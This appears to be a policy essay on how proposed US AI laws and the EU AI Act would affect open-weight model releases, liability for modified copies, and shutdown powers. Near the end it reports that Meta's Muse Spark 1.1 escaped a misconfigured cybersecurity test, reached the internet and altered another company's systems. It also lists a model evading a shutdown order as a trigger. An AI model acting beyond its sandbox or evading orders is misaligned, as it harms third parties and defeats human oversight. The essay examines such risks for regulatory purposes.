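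The sponsors promise civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months. This timing is backwards for open weights, because an emergency order works well against a model on a company's servers, while the routine tests that would come later matter most before weights are published.

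The FRONTIER Act would interfere least with a release. Its July text, in Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, defines "deploy" partly as making a frontier model available to a third party in interstate or foreign commerce, which appears to cover publishing weights for anyone to download. The earlier *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* expressly counted the release of an open-source model as deployment.

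Some of the July bill's other provisions make less sense once weights are public. For example, the bill treats unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, along with loss of control of the model and harm from a catastrophic risk. Anyone is allowed to download published weights, so a developer that releases them would avoid one kind of report that its closed competitors might have to file, even though publication would spread the model's capabilities far more widely than a theft would.

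### Which developers the bills would cover

The proposals focus on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet* analyses an early House draft, which covered developers that had used 10^26 operations to train a model and had at least $50 million in revenue the previous year. Those with $500 million faced heavier duties, including outside audits twice a year. The later bills may use different thresholds.

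A common rule of thumb shows how far home models are from that computing threshold:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens. Training a dense 27-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text would take about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, or 6 per cent of the threshold. A model the size of Mistral Large 4, which uses about 50 billion parameters per token, would reach 11 per cent. A model would have to use about 460 billion parameters per token to cross the threshold with that much text. Later training stages add to these figures, sometimes considerably, but a model that runs on a laptop would still be far below the threshold.

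According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI, and generally to models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Many small developers and volunteers would be exempt because they fall below both thresholds.

But small models often depend on large ones. A developer can train a small model on answers from its own larger model, so a rule that delays the large one could also delay or weaken the small one that people run at home. A company that publishes both might also decide that releasing a wide range of open models is no longer worth the legal work.

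The AI Kill Switch Act may be a more serious problem for covered developers that publish weights. It would require them to build the technical capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for violations. A company can do this for the copies on its own servers. If a court decided that the duty extended to every copy, no covered developer could comply after publishing weights, and the Act would effectively ban the largest companies from releasing weights openly.

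Events that could trigger a shutdown order include a model evading an earlier order, conduct that kills at least ten people, and economic damage of at least $100 million. Such an order would be far less effective against an open-weight model than against a hosted one.

### Who would answer for a modified copy

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Because people often modify open-weight models, it matters whether the original developer remains responsible for modified versions. For example, a company might publish a model that a stranger retrains for office work, and the retrained version might delete another firm's files. The fault could come from the original developer's work or from the retraining, and the developer could not have tested the retrained version before releasing the original.

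The word "unintended" could limit this liability. If a criminal removes a model's refusals and orders it to attack a hospital, the criminal intended the attack. A rule on unintended actions fits an agent that goes wrong during an ordinary task much better than it fits deliberate misuse, which is what people usually fear from open weights.

Lawmakers could instead make whoever fine-tunes a model responsible for the modified copy, as its developer. That would protect companies that publish weights, but it could leave an injured person with nobody worth suing, because the person who modified the model may be anonymous or have no money.

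The July version of the FRONTIER Act excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. A developer could use that exception if someone attached its model to a harmful program that would have worked without it. The exception would help the developer less if the model had found the victim's weak point.

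### Whether the SAFE AI Act would end open releases

The SAFE AI Act is the toughest of the three bills, so supporters of open weights have the most reason to worry about it. None of the powers that Hashim and colleagues describe would ban publishing weights as such. A developer could still publish a model that met the government's standards, and most models that people run at home are far less capable than the strongest hosted ones.

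Whether the most powerful models could still be released openly would depend on later decisions by officials and courts. If CAISI tested models with their trained-in refusals intact, many open-weight models might pass. If it removed the refusals before testing, as it should to learn what attackers could do, a very capable model could fail as an open release but pass as a hosted one. That would end open releases of the most capable models without affecting the others.

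Unless the final bill limits liability for modified copies, the risk of being held liable could deter cautious companies from publishing a model's weights even after government evaluators have found it safe enough to release. A company that hosts a model can reduce its risk over time by monitoring how customers use it and correcting faults, whereas one that publishes the weights accepts the risk of every later use at release.

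The Manhattan Institute proposes a safe harbour for open weights, a legal protection for those who meet certain conditions. Congress could combine the two ideas by protecting a developer from claims over other people's modifications if the model had passed the tests, including tests with its refusals removed. Developers would then have a reason to cooperate with the evaluators, and the public would lose access only to models that failed.

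### What the European Union exempts

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already distinguishes open-source models from others. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, took effect in August 2025. Developers normally must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must also have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

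The Act exempts open-source developers from the documentation duties but not from the copyright policy or the summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or excludes companies with too many users. A model that the G7 would call "weights available" would therefore usually not qualify.

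The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most powerful ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the early House draft. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens would cross the threshold if it used more than about 46 billion parameters per token. With the same amount of training data, a 27-billion-parameter model would stay below the threshold, and one the size of Mistral Large 4 would be slightly above it.

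The European guidelines also partly address modified copies. Someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Fine-tuning a model on a gaming PC falls far below that threshold. Above it, the new duties cover only the changes.

European developers don't need a licence before they publish weights, so the EU's AI Act is less strict on this point than MONITOR. The Commission can still order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. For published weights, "recall" can mean little more than removing the official download and asking others to do the same.

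### Old copies, new downloads and future releases

Governments could try to remove copies of open-weight models that people already have, stop sites from distributing a published model, or prevent a developer from publishing it. These tasks are very different, but the American debate about whether a ban would work often does not distinguish between them.

The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that a ban would come too late because people share published weights around the world "in minutes". A data centre could copy even the largest models that quickly. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would take 19 minutes to download over a 10-gigabit data-centre connection, compared with 31 hours over a 100-megabit home connection.

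Peng is right about copies that people already hold. To remove them, the government would have to find out who had downloaded the model and search their disks, including those of people in other countries. None of the three December proposals seems designed for such searches.

MacCarthy makes a stronger case that a ban could limit a model's continued distribution. He argues that people need a hub such as Hugging Face to get a model, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run it, and that American law can reach all of these companies. He says a ban would drive the model underground, and most ordinary companies and users would not seek it out there. He compares a ban to gun control and to laws against copyright infringement and child pornography, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

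A ban on hosting models would restrict large ones more than small ones. Few people can run Kimi K3 without rented servers, so a ban would stop most Americans from using it even if the file stayed available abroad. But someone could get a nine-billion-parameter model from a Chinese hub, through BitTorrent or from a friend's disk, and run it on a laptop without anyone else knowing. MacCarthy's argument is therefore strongest for the largest models, which are also the most likely to fail a safety test.

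Peng also objects that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because bad actors abroad would download the model anyway. Whether that matters depends on what the ban is meant to prevent. If the main worry is that businesses will use unreliable agents that accidentally break into other people's systems, a ban on legitimate businesses would stop the use that causes the harm. But it would do little to stop a foreign group planning an attack, and it would keep the model from defenders.

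Joe Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still reduce the risk, but "only at the right chokepoints". The developer is the most obvious chokepoint before publication, because a single company holds the file and an order to that company can keep the model from everyone. Publication weakens legal control as well as practical control, because American export rules generally exclude technology that its owner has already made public.

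Chips are another possible chokepoint, and the one Amodei put first. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors, which are much harder to copy or hide than a file. Chip controls can slow a foreign developer that would ignore an American order, but they don't prevent it from releasing the models it does manage to train.

| Target | Who could enforce a ban | What gets in the way | Whose argument fits best |
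|---|---|---|---|
| Copies people already have | Police, by searching private computers | Unknown owners, many of them abroad | Peng's |
| Continued distribution | Hubs and cloud companies | Foreign hubs and direct sharing | MacCarthy's for very large models, Peng's for small ones |
| Future releases | The developer, before publication | Developers outside American jurisdiction | Khawam's |

American law works best against future releases by American developers. But if only they stopped publishing, users could switch to the next Qwen or Kimi model from China. To address this, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow, technical risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He would also require safety testing for any model sold in the United States, open or closed. A foreign developer that wants American customers would then have a reason to cooperate, but one that gives its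 model away and expects no American income would have much less reason.

### How saved models fall behind

A ban on new releases would not break anyone's saved model, but the model would gradually fall behind. If hosted models kept improving and nobody published new weights, the lag would grow by a month every month:

lag of the best saved model = lag when releases stopped + time since then

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months. If new open-weight releases halted, that lag would grow to 16 months after one year and 28 months after two. Models small enough to run on one gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind in 2025. If they started from that same lag, they would be 30 to 36 months behind after a two-year halt.

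In the comparison of old and new models on one MacBook Pro, scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning rose 15 points between September 2024 and April 2026, and answers became almost three times as fast. The laptop's owner would have missed both improvements if releases had stopped in September 2024.

An old model can summarise a letter or play a familiar character as well as it did when released, but it becomes less useful for programming, because software changes, and for questions about recent events, although a search tool can supply some of the missing facts. Owners can also fine-tune old weights, perhaps on answers from newer hosted models, and improved runtimes may make them faster. These measures would slow the decline but probably wouldn't stop it, because few volunteers can afford the training that produces a much better model.

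Some dangers of an old model fade faster than others. A model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less threatening as defenders use newer models to find and repair the same flaws, but instructions for producing a dangerous virus would work as well in ten years as they do now. Halting new releases would therefore reduce the risk from hacking more reliably than the risk from biological knowledge already in circulation, and the case for careful testing before publication is strongest for biology.

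After a halt to new open-weight releases, adults who self-host to avoid age checks or a company's control could keep their privacy and their own rules, but their models would fall further behind hosted ones each year.

### Companies that stop publishing without being told to

Developers can cause the same decline by withholding their models' weights, which no law requires them to publish. Anthropic has not released the weights of any of its models. Meta published the Llama models on which many companion sites relied, but it kept the weights of Muse Spark 1.1 private and offered the model only as a hosted service. According to MacCarthy, Meta planned in August 2026 to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2.

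A company may withhold weights to charge for access, to prevent misuse or to stop competitors from copying its work. In each case, people cannot run the model at home, and they can neither vote on the decision nor appeal it. A company can also switch between releasing and withholding weights much faster than Congress can change the law, as Meta's plans for Muse Spark showed.

Muse Spark 1.1 also shows why a developer might hesitate. Irregular, an outside testing company, misconfigured the environment for a cybersecurity test, and the model reached the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta made the model available through its API on 9 July and disclosed the incident on 5 August. MacCarthy argues that Meta's intention to publish the weights of version 1.2 is no reason to test it less rigorously.

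If anything, the open version needs more testing. Those two dates are 27 days apart. If people downloaded Muse Spark 1.2 as often as OpenAI's larger open-weight model, a fault found 27 days after publication would already be in about 2.7 million downloaded copies.
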